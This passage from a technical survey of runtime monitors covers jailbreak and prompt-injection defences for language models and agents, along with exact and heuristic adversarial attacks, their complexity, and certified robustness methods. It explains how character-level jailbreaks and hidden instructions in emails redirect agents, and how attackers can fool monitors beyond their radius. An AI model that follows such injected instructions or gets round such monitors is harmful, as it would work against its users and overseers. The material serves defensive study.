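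Repeating a question to check a model's answer is almost useless for some questions. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), SelfCheckGPT had an AUC of 0.58 on a set of questions about scientists, little better than guessing. A checker with the scientists' full profiles reached 0.987, but a monitor has such reference material only for some subjects.

These later experiments repeated the question or changed its layout rather than rewording it, which might have caught more of the errors. Their detectors also ran on fairly small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters in the studies by Darshan, Tan and their colleagues, so the detection rates may not hold for the largest current models.

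### Disturbing a hostile prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of characters found by automatic search. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed in *SmoothLLM* that such a string often stops working when a few of its characters change, much as an adversarial image near the decision boundary returns to its original class after a small change.

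SmoothLLM makes N copies of every prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers all the copies, and a separate test checks whether each response contains forbidden content. SmoothLLM then returns one of the responses whose test result matches the majority, so the user gets a refusal if most of the responses are refusals.

If each altered copy independently defeats the jailbreak with probability α, the chance that the vote blocks it is

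P = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.8, one copy blocks the jailbreak 80% of the time, and a vote among ten does so 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4, the vote among ten succeeds only 37% of the time, which is worse than a single copy. Voting therefore helps only if random changes usually break the attack.

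Without SmoothLLM, one automatic-search attack succeeded on 98% of prompts against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, two open models from 2023. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of each prompt and randomly replaced characters in them, both rates fell below 1%. Two copies, which require one more model call than usual, cut the rates to about 14% and 3%. The method was less effective against jailbreaks in fluent language, which depend less on exact characters, and only halved the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna and GPT-4.

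Random character changes also make ordinary prompts harder for the model to understand. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues reduced this problem by using the altered copies only for the vote. If the prompt passes the vote, the user gets the model's response to the original text. On a test of instruction following, this version did as well as the unprotected model.

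*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) later criticised random character changes for reducing ordinary performance too much, and proposed changes that preserve the prompt's meaning instead.

### Comparing the responses

SmoothLLM has to recognise a forbidden response, so it can miss attacks whose results look harmless. One example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model processes. A hidden instruction might make a spam filter label a fraudulent message "not spam", which is not a forbidden response.

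*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for disagreement between a model's responses to eight altered versions of a prompt. It makes these versions by inserting punctuation, inserting a marker at random places, or translating the text into another language and back. It inserts more markers into sentences that contain the prompt's most frequent words, because many jailbreaks repeat their key instructions.

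The model answers all eight versions, and JailGuard converts each response into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. For each response, it measures the similarity to all the others and scales these similarities to add up to 1. It then compares the scaled similarities for each pair of responses using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which VisionGuard also uses, and flags the prompt if any pair differs by 0.02 or more. It also flags the prompt if every response is a refusal, since eight refusals would otherwise count as perfect agreement.

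The text experiments used GPT-3.5, with 4,000 successful attacks (half jailbreaks, half prompt injections) and 6,000 ordinary prompts. JailGuard caught 86.1% of the attacks. The best version of SmoothLLM caught only 45.0%, largely because it wasn't designed for prompt injection. However, the reported precision implies that JailGuard wrongly flagged about 14% of ordinary prompts, compared with 6% for SmoothLLM. If one prompt in a hundred were an attack, only about one in 17 of JailGuard's flags would be correct.

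*JailGuard* reports results for the whole data set, including the 70% used to choose the alterations and the threshold, so performance on new attacks could be worse. The monitor makes eight extra calls for every prompt, but they can run at the same time, and accuracy fell only slightly with four calls.

In a separate test on images with the multimodal model MiniGPT-4, JailGuard caught 88% of 400 attacks and wrongly flagged about 21% of ordinary inputs.

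### Probing agents without causing harm

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by editing files or sending messages, so running an altered request can have real consequences. If a monitor let an agent carry out five reworded versions of a payment request, the agent might make five extra payments. *Planarian* (2026) lists deleted files, wrongly installed software and incorrect database entries as examples of the damage agents can do.

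The monitor can avoid such damage by having the agent propose its next action and stopping it before it acts. *MELON* (2025) uses this idea to detect prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to forward private documents. The monitor runs the agent a second time with the same email but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. If the agent proposes forwarding the documents in both runs, the instruction probably came from the email, since the second run did not include the user's request. The monitor therefore treats matching actions as a warning sign.

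*AgentSentry* (2026) extends the comparison to four versions of the same step, pairing the original or a masked user request with the original or a cleaned version of what the agent's tools returned. The agent proposes an action in each version but doesn't carry it out. If it proposes the forwarding under both requests when it sees the original email, but not when it sees the cleaned one, the email is the likely cause.

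A monitor that checks only the agent's next action can miss problems that develop over several steps. To check later steps, it needs an isolated copy of the agent's environment in which the altered run can continue. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) requires that any fixed sequence of actions, up to a stated length, lead to each result with the same probability in the copy as in the original.

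Copying only the files may not meet that requirement. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) also includes the state of running programs, such as their open connections and random-number generators, and the conversation the agent can see. If any of these differs, the agent may behave differently for a reason unrelated to the probe.

Each probe also becomes slow and uses more memory if the monitor has to make the copy by saving the files and restarting every program. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) proposes copying the live session instead. Outside services are harder to handle because the monitor usually can't copy a bank's computers or recall an email, so it has to use a simulated service or stop the probe before the agent contacts the real one. For machines in the physical world, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) starts from a digital representation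 of the observed situation, so the result depends on how accurate that representation is.

Even with a perfect copy, two runs may differ without either being wrong. One agent might fix a bug by editing a function, and another by replacing it. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, concludes that tests of agents must define how much variation is acceptable. A monitor could, for example, ignore the order in which an agent reads files but flag any run that deletes a file or sends data to a new address.

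## What does it prove when the search finds an adversarial input, or fails to?

If an attack finds an input within the radius for which the model gives a different answer, the model is not locally robust at the original input. Finding none proves local robustness only if the attack is exact, meaning that it finds an adversarial example whenever there is one. Heuristic attacks, which include DeepFool, the iterated attack and the others described so far, can miss adversarial examples, but monitors use them because exact attacks are far slower.

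### Counter-Attack and its guarantee

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, worked out what a monitor can guarantee when its attack is exact. Their monitor, Counter-Attack, attacks every input and flags it if the attack succeeds within the radius. The system's output is

k(x) if ‖a(x) − x‖ > ε, and ★ otherwise,

where k(x) is the monitored model's answer to x, a(x) is the nearest input with a different answer that the attack finds, and ★ is a flag.

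With an exact attack, nobody can change an input by ε or less and get the system to accept a different answer. The proof relies on distance being the same in both directions. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, where ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and k(x′) ≠ k(x):

1. Since x′ is within ε of x, x is also within ε of x′.
2. The two inputs get different answers, so x is an adversarial example for x′.
3. An exact attack on x′ therefore finds x, or something at least as close.
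4. The monitor flags x′.

The monitor does not need access to x. In the opening example, the classifier labels (1, 1) "positive". An attacker who moves this point a distance of 0.5, to (0.7, 0.6), gets the label "negative", but the new point is 0.1 from the decision boundary, so a monitor with a radius of 0.5 flags it.

In the printed theorem, attacks with a radius "greater than or equal to" ε fail. This must be a slip, because the proof works only for changes of at most ε, and Marro and Lombardi later discuss larger changes that fool the monitor. In the example, moving (1, 1) by 1.0 to (0.4, 0.2) gives a score of −3 and a distance to the boundary of 0.6, and the monitor accepts the label "negative".

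The theorem holds for any classifier, however its developers trained it. A flag doesn't count as a success for the attacker under the theorem, so someone who only wants to stop the system from answering may still be able to.

The protection for an accepted input extends further than ε, because two accepted inputs with different answers must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the point halfway between them would lie within ε of both and would have to share its answer with both, which is impossible. With a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm, an attacker who starts from an accepted image must change some colour value by at least 17 steps to get a different answer accepted.

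The protection shrinks if the attacker's limit uses a different norm from the monitor's. Marro and Lombardi prove how to convert the radius between norms. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so a monitor that checks Euclidean distances up to 0.5 covers changes in the maximum norm only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, because changing every value by that much gives a Euclidean distance of 0.5. In the other direction, a monitor with a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm covers Euclidean changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.03, because a single value could account for the whole change. The Euclidean limit that RobustBench uses is 16 times as large.

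### The price of the guarantee

An exact monitor also flags every ordinary input at which the model is not locally robust. If x′ is an adversarial example for x, then x is also an adversarial example for x′, so the monitor flags both, and the flags don't show which input came from an attacker.

Counter-Attack therefore protects the system only by withholding answers. If an attacker could have changed the model's answer by altering the input by at most ε, the monitor would have withheld the answer to the original input as well. Otherwise, the model was already safe at that radius without the monitor.

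Even with the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, an exact monitor with a radius of 8/255 would flag about 20% of all photographs even though the model classified them correctly. The true figure could be higher, because RobustBench's attacks are heuristic and may have missed some adversarial examples. Marro and Lombardi therefore recommend combining the monitor with training the model against attacks.

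### What each result proves

Besides attacking the model, a monitor can calculate a lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Methods that do this analyze all the possible changes to the input together instead of trying them one at a time.

| Method | Result | What it proves about the input |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic attack | finds an adversarial example within ε | the model is not locally robust |
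| Heuristic attack | finds none within ε | nothing |
| Exact attack | finds an adversarial example within ε | the model is not locally robust |
| Exact attack | finds none within ε | the model is locally robust |
| Lower bound | above ε | the model is locally robust |
| Lower bound | ε or less | nothing |

Anyone can confirm a successful attack, regardless of how it found the input, by measuring the size of the change and running the model once on the changed input.

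Together, a heuristic attack and a lower bound can settle many cases. Suppose the attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.30, and the lower bound is 0.20. The nearest adversarial example is then between 0.20 and 0.30 away, so the model is locally robust at this input for a radius of 0.15 but not for 0.35. A radius of 0.25 remains undecided, and the monitor could run an exact attack on just this input if there is time.

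If the monitor can't determine whether the model is locally robust at an input, its designers have to choose whether it flags or accepts that input. Flagging all undecided inputs guarantees that the monitor catches every adversarial example made with a change of at most ε. Such an example has a boundary distance of at most ε, so no valid lower bound on that distance can exceed ε, and the monitor will flag it. However, the monitor will also flag some inputs at which the model is locally robust. Accepting undecided inputs avoids those false alarms but loses the guarantee.

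### Why an exact search is hard

Finding an adversarial example belongs to a class of problems called NP, in which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, although finding one may take much longer. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in almost no time by looking up its 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

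Marro and Lombardi prove that finding an adversarial example is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A ReLU network uses only addition, multiplication by constants and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, since a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "A, or B, or not C". Solving it means choosing which statements are true so that every condition holds. The corresponding network works like this:

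1. It has one input number between 0 and 1 for each statement. A number above ½ means that the statement is true.
2. When every number is exactly ½, the network answers "no".
3. At any other input, it answers "yes" if all the conditions hold, and "no" otherwise.

The attack starts from an input whose values are all ½ and can change each value by up to ½, so it can reach every combination of true and false. An adversarial example exists exactly when the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, so an exact attack that always finished quickly would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

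An adversarial example is a short proof that the model is not locally robust. The complementary problem is to prove that the model is locally robust, meaning that no adversarial example exists, and nobody knows an equally short kind of proof for this that works for every network.

"Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems can't be solved that fast, Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, but nobody has proved it. A stronger assumption, that the time for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of statements, turned out to be false in October 2026. An internal Claude model discovered a faster algorithm, which Anthropic (2026) published in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. OpenAI announced a similar result at about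 the same time, but its algorithm offers no practical speed-up. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

### How hard it is to fool the monitor beyond its radius

An attacker who can make changes larger than ε may be able to get a wrong answer past even an exact monitor. If the attacker's limit is ε′, the task is to find an input x′ that meets two conditions:

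- x′ is within ε′ of x, and the model gives it the answer the attacker wants.
- Every input within ε of x′ gets that same answer, so the monitor has no reason to flag it.

Checking the second condition for even one candidate requires proving local robustness. Marro and Lombardi prove that the attacker's task is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?" Computer scientists conjecture that these hardest problems would remain difficult even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.

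Attacking an ordinary, unmonitored classifier is never harder than NP, because one run of the model is enough to check a candidate. With Counter-Attack, the defender has an NP-complete problem and the attacker has one that is probably harder. When the defence is to train a robust model, the defender probably has the harder problem. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding parameters that make a ReLU network locally robust at just one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while attacking the finished network is only NP-complete. They suggest this is one reason researchers keep breaking defences that rely on training.

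A network that gives every input the same answer is locally robust everywhere and very easy to build. The training theorem avoids this trivial solution by letting the problem restrict which parameters are allowed. In the proof, the parameters can only be 0 or 1, and they represent part of a logic puzzle.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A completeness result describes the hardest cases of a problem, and other cases may be easy. In the linear example, the attacker fooled the monitor without searching, by moving the point (1, 1) twice the monitor's radius in the obvious direction. Marro and Lombardi expect the monitor to be easy to fool whenever ε′ is much larger than ε.

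The networks in the proofs are built to encode logic puzzles, unlike networks trained for practical tasks such as recognising road signs. *Computational Complexity* makes a similar point about NP problems, which may have no fast method that works for every case and still be solved with little difficulty in the cases people care about. Programs already solve many large logic puzzles.

Marro and Lombardi accept that their results apply only in the worst case, but they expect them to matter more widely. They argue that ordinary networks can learn rules as complicated as logic formulas, and that logic puzzles in which one choice must work against every reply are much harder in practice than 3-SAT. This is a reasonable conjecture about typical networks, but they haven't proved it, so a designer can't rely on Σ₂ᵖ-completeness as a security guarantee the way they can rely on the theorem about changes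 up to ε.

### How close heuristic attacks come to the exact distance

Marro and Lombardi also measured how much a monitor loses by using heuristic attacks. They compared the distances these attacks find with the exact distances for 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images.

For each image set, they trained three small network designs in three ways: ordinary training, training against attacks, and training against attacks with extra steps that make the network easier to analyse. The 18 networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. The networks were not very accurate, correctly classifying 84% to 96% of the MNIST digits and 32% to 56% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

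On every image they ran seven heuristic methods, including DeepFool, the iterated attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack and random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example any of them found. They used MIPVerify to calculate the exact distance to the nearest one. MIPVerify describes the network as a set of equations and inequalities. A ReLU either passes a number through or replaces it with zero, so MIPVerify needs a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU whose state could change. The largest network had 100 ReLUs, which gives up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. An optimisation program searches these combinations for the nearest adversarial example, ruling out large groups at once. It had up to two hours for the main search on each image.

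The distances found by the heuristic attacks were on average 4.09% larger than the exact ones for MNIST and 2.21% larger for CIFAR-10. The difference was less than 1/255, the smallest step in pixel value in an ordinary image file, for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images.

The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, or five years on one processor core. That is a little over an hour for each combination of image and network, including test runs. A faster version of the heuristic attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, or 0.7 seconds per combination. The distances it found were nearly as good, at 4.65% above the exact ones for MNIST and 2.04% for CIFAR-10.

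On MNIST, the best single attack gave distances 11% too high on average, and using the best group of three attacks cut this to 4.7%. Leaving out the one-step attack and the random noise made no noticeable difference, so a monitor can skip both when time is short.

### Correcting the distances

An overestimate makes the monitor wrongly accept an input only when the radius lies between the true distance and the estimate. If the true distance is 0.100 and the attack finds 0.104, the monitor wrongly accepts the input at a radius of 0.102, but decides correctly at 0.09 or 0.11.

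A predictable overestimate does little harm, because the monitor can correct for it. If an attack always reported distances exactly 10% too high, dividing by 1.1 would give the true distance. To measure predictability, Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line that predicts the exact distance from the attack's distance, then calculated R², the share of the variation in exact distances that the line accounts for. R² averaged 0.992 for MNIST and 0.997 for CIFAR-10, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

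They then fitted cautious corrections. The most cautious setting was meant to limit overestimates of the true distance to 1% of images. On images not used in the fitting, the actual share was close to 1% for nearly every network, though it averaged 4.1% for one. A monitor with this setting would miss few fragile answers on similar images, but it would raise more false alarms.

The correction is based on test images that Marro and Lombardi had not altered. An attacker may look for inputs on which the monitor's attack does unusually badly, and the 1% figure might not apply to them.

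### The cases that the exact method could not solve

MIPVerify failed to find the exact distance for an average of 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. Marro and Lombardi left these images out of the comparison, so it doesn't show how close the heuristic attacks came to the exact distance on them. The averages combine networks with very different results, as this selection shows.

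| Network | Parameters | Images left unsolved | Average overestimate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A, ordinary training | 79,510 | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| MNIST C, trained against attacks | 3,098 | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10 A, ordinary training | 18,234 | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 B, ordinary training | 11,330 | 43.7% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 C, ordinary training | 1,922 | 0% | 2.1% |

Heuristic attacks could also do worst on the images that an exact solver cannot solve. For the CIFAR-10 B network, the small average error covers only slightly more than half of the images.

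Even when the solver settles a case, its answer is exact only for the network as a mathematical object. A computer rounds numbers as it calculates, and the result can depend on the precision it uses and the order in which it adds them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks deliberately built to misbehave because of such rounding differences, and tests whether verification programs detect them. MIPVerify wrongly reported that the network was safe in four of the five kinds of test. A monitor's guarantee could therefore fail if someone else supplied the model, or if the solver and the running system calculate differently. The result doesn't show that rounding often causes errors in ordinary networks, because these were designed to exploit it.

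### Does this carry over to large models?

The experiment can't settle this directly. ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, has about 25 million parameters, more than 300 times as many as the largest network that Marro and Lombardi tested. They chose small networks because they needed exact distances to compare the attacks with, and these take too long to calculate for bigger networks.

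In the experiment, size alone did not make the attacks less accurate. On MNIST, the errors were smallest for the design with the most parameters. Training against attacks had a clearer effect, raising the average overestimate in all six designs compared with ordinary training (from 1.6% to 4.4% for the CIFAR-10 A network, for example). Models trained this way are also the ones that a monitor suits best.

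RobustBench gives some evidence about larger models, because further attacks lowered the AutoAttack scores of MeanSparse and the 2021 entry described earlier. Of the correct answers that survived AutoAttack, at least 2.9% were fragile on MeanSparse and at least 9.9% on the 2021 entry. A monitor running AutoAttack would have accepted all those fragile answers. Both models had weaknesses that prompted further testing, so these figures aren't an average for large models.

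A failed heuristic attack is evidence, but not proof, that the model is locally robust at that input. Suppose the model is not locally robust at 30 of every 100 inputs. If the attack finds an adversarial example for 95% of those 30, the monitor accepts 71.5 inputs on average, and the model is not robust at 1.5 of them, or about 2%. If the attack finds one for only 60%, the monitor accepts 82 inputs, and the model is not robust at 12 of them, or about 15%. How much operators can rely on an accepted answer depends on how often the attack misses, and they can't learn that from the monitor's output.

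### Testing an attack with planted examples

A test by Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, can expose a weak attack without exact distances. It changes the model so that an adversarial example must exist, and then checks whether the attack finds one. They designed it for researchers who propose a defence against adversarial examples and report that attacks on it fail, since such a failure may only mean that the attack was weak. For each ordinary input x, the test works as follows:

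1. It generates random altered copies of x. Some are well within the radius, and at least one is exactly at a distance of ε.
2. It runs the copies through every layer of the model except the last.
3. It trains a new last layer to give the answer 0 for x and the inner copies, and 1 for the copies at distance ε.
4. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every copy at distance ε is an adversarial example for x. If it doesn't, the test skips x.
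5. The researchers run their attack on the changed model and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

The score is the share of inputs for which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The test keeps nearly all of the original model, so whatever hinders an attack on the original is likely to hinder it in the test too.

The control is random guessing, with about 100 random changes within the radius for an attack with 100 steps. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the planted examples were too easy to find, and a high score is weak evidence that the attack searches well.

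Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it for 11. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Against one of these two, the original attack found planted examples for only 4% of inputs, because an error in the code let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. After they fixed the error and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, that figure rose to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

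These results suggest that so many defences fail because their inventors often tested them with attacks that were too weak, which is a simpler explanation than computational complexity.

The other newly broken defence was a detector of adversarial examples. The original attack had tried to fool only the classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues built an attack that targeted the detector as well, and robust accuracy fell from the reported 99% to below 12%.

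The test for detectors has two versions to catch this kind of mistake. In the regular version, the planted examples are ones that the detector doesn't flag. An attack that ignores the detector might still find these by luck, so in the inverted version the attack has to find planted examples that the detector does flag. An attack must pass both versions to show that it responds to the detector. Researchers could use the same pair of tests when they claim that nobody can evade an adversarial runtime monitor.

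### What a passed test leaves open

An attack that passes the test may still be too weak for the original model. Two of the 13 flawed evaluations passed. In one, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack was sound, but the researchers had directed it away from the predicted class instead of the true one. When the model had misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. Attacking the predicted class is an error when measuring robust accuracy, but a monitor has to do it.

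The test can be made easier or harder. Adding copies at distance ε makes it easier by giving the attack more targets, and adding inner copies makes the new layer harder to fool. Placing the layer's decision boundary closer to the planted examples also makes the test harder, because the attack has a smaller region to find. On one defence, two weak attacks scored worse as the boundary moved closer, while a stronger attack kept a perfect score. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes if random guessing does much worse at that setting.

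An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Against four of the defences, the improved attack scored below 0.95 but greatly reduced the measured robustness. Any adversarial example that such an attack finds is valid, but when it finds none, there is less reason to trust the model's answer.

Developers could run the same test on a monitor's attack before release, using the monitor's own radius and step limit. If the attack found planted examples for only 60% of inputs, they would know that it needed more steps or a different method. They couldn't conclude that it misses 40% of real adversarial examples, because the difficulty of the planted ones depends on the settings the developers chose.

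Strong attacks can miss some adversarial examples. *SoundnessBench* (2024) presents networks trained to contain adversarial examples that a set of strong attacks fails to find. Of its 26 networks, 22 have at least seven of these examples. They tend to lie very close to the decision boundary, so the model only just gives them a different answer. Ordinary networks may contain few examples like these, but a monitor using the same attacks would accept the inputs that have them nearby.

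These networks are useful for checking programs that claim to prove local robustness. Normally, when neither an attack nor a verification program finds an adversarial example, nobody knows whether one exists. A 2025 contest for such programs included a version of the benchmark in which, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case has a known adversarial example, so a program that reports any of these cases as robust probably has a bug.

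## Can each answer be certified in the time available?

A monitor usually cannot certify every answer for a camera that delivers 30 images a second, because a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds and a full certificate for one photograph can take minutes. At that speed, a monitor can prove local robustness only if developers have designed the network to make the proof easy. Certificates are much more practical when an answer can wait, as with a loan application.

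There are three main ways to certify a single answer: take a vote among the model's answers on noisy copies of the input, limit how fast the model's scores can change as the input changes, or calculate how much any change within the radius could alter those scores. Methods that need less computation estimate robustness without proving it.

### Randomised smoothing

Random noise is a weak way to search for adversarial examples, but it can prove that a vote is stable. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a smoothed model, whose answer to an input is the class that the original model gives most often to noisy copies of it. The noise changes each value in the input by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares for a neural network, so the procedure estimates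 them:

1. The original model classifies 100 noisy copies, and the most common class becomes the guess.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and the procedure counts the votes for the guess.
3. From this count, the procedure calculates p, a lower confidence bound on the guess's true share of the vote. With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least p.
4. If p is above ½, the procedure returns the guess with a certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

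Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. Reaching p = 0.99 requires about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes.

The proof bounds how quickly the vote share can fall as the input moves. In the worst case, the original model has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. After a move of length r, the guess still has a vote share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. With the figures above, a move of 1.0 could lower the share from 99% to 63%, and a move of 1.16 could lower it to 50%, so any shorter move leaves the guess with a majority. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

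R is a Euclidean distance. A change of size 1.0 could alter a thousand pixels by 8 steps each on the scale from 0 to 255. If an attacker spread the change evenly over all 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph, a radius of 1.16 would cover a change of less than one step in each value.

### What the smoothing certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so the system has to act on the result of the vote instead of the monitored model's own answer. The monitored model may give a different answer in a small region right beside the input, and random noise would almost never land in that region.

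The certificate also holds only with a stated probability. At 99.9% confidence, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the smoothed model's answer can change. On a camera stream of 1,800 frames a minute, that allows up to 1.8 invalid certificates a minute on average.

Large radii need many votes because a small sample can't show that a share is close to 100%. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound p on the share is only 0.001^(1/n) at the same confidence level. With σ = 0.5, this gives the following upper limits on the radius.

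| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

With nine copies or fewer, p is below ½ and the procedure always abstains.

On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, the full procedure took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. Finding the winner of the vote without calculating a radius took 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet photograph when using 100 copies. This faster procedure also abstains when the vote is too close, which a monitor would treat as a flag. It abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

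Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the noise hides detail. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed ImageNet model classified about 57% of photographs correctly, and it was both correct and certified at a radius of 1.0 on only 37%. The original model also has to be trained to recognise noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured the effect of this training on CIFAR-10 with the same noise level. The procedure returned the correct class and a positive radius for 63.4% of images when the model had been trained with noise, and for 8.4% when it hadn't. Developers therefore usually can't add smoothing to a finished model without retraining it.

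### Faster smoothing

The simplest way to save time is to stop sampling once the votes are clear enough, which still bases each certificate on real votes. In Lin and colleagues' timings on an A100 graphics card, one such method cut the time for a CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds, and for an ImageNet photograph from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) does the voting before deployment. It runs the vote on each training image, then trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. The surrogate can be overconfident, so the method compares its predictions with real votes on a separate set of images and calculates a safety margin to subtract from every later prediction. If the surrogate predicts a share of 0.97 and the margin is 0.05, the bound is 0.92, which gives a radius of 0.35 with σ = 0.25.

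At run time, one call to the surrogate replaces 10,000 calls to the original model. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate gave correct, certified answers for 70.26% of images, compared with 70.88% for voting with the original model. Park and colleagues estimate that the computation saved exceeds the computation used in preparation after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, which a camera delivers in less than an hour.

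The guarantee is weaker, however. In the main comparison, Park and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 25% for both methods, far above the 0.1% that Cohen and colleagues used. The surrogate's guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration images used to set the safety margin. A change in the weather could break that assumption, and so could an attacker, whose inputs come from a different source.

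Lin and colleagues propose a third method, which approximates the network near the input with a linear formula and draws the votes from a distribution calculated from that formula. The method took 0.7 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, it cut the time for a compact network from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds. The confidence bound covers only the votes drawn from the approximation, although Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee.

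With the new method, the researchers reported correct, certified answers for 85.4% of CIFAR-10 images, using a network trained without noise. When they took 100,000 real votes from a network also trained without noise, the correct class won a provable majority on only 8.4% of images. If both figures come from the same network, as the description suggests, most of the new certificates can't hold for the smoothed model. A monitor should treat the method's radius as an estimate.

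### Lipschitz bounds

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance r changes its output by at most Lr. If the gap between the model's two highest scores is too large for such changes to close, the model's answer is certified to stay the same for every input within distance r.

Let m be that gap, and suppose the difference between any two scores has the constant L. A change of size r can then reduce the winner's lead over any rival by at most Lr. The lead was at least m to begin with, so the winner stays ahead as long as Lr is less than m. The certified radius is therefore

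R = m / L.

If L limits each score separately, the winner could fall by Lr while a rival rises by Lr, and the radius is m/(2L).

For the linear classifier in the opening example, the score serves as the gap and L is 5. The bound m/L equals the boundary distances calculated there because a linear score changes at the same rate everywhere.

Developers calculate L once, before release. At run time, the monitor only has to do one subtraction and one division on the scores from the original model call. The certificate applies to the monitored model itself and doesn't depend on chance.

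Finding a useful L for a deep network is difficult. Calculating the smallest valid constant is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems described earlier. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a quick upper limit. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the scores can change by at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 per unit of distance. A gap of 5 would then certify a radius of only about 0.005. The true radius could be far larger, because no single change is likely to be doubled at every layer. Cohen and colleagues describe such whole-network bounds as very loose for networks that can learn complicated functions.

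One remedy is to constrain the layers during training so that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A gap of 0.4 between the top two scores then certifies a radius of 0.4 if the constant applies to the gap, or 0.2 if it applies to each score. The constraint limits what the network can learn, and developers have to choose it before training.

Sampling can also estimate L near one input, as the CLEVER score does, but the samples may miss the steepest direction, so the estimate is not a certificate.

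The same reasoning applies to smoothing. A later result that Cohen and colleagues cite shows that Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the exact vote share, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Φ⁻¹(p) is zero when the share is one half, so dividing its value by 1/σ gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) again. Adding noise makes any model's vote change slowly, so the network itself does not have to change slowly as it does in Lipschitz training.

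### How a formal verifier works

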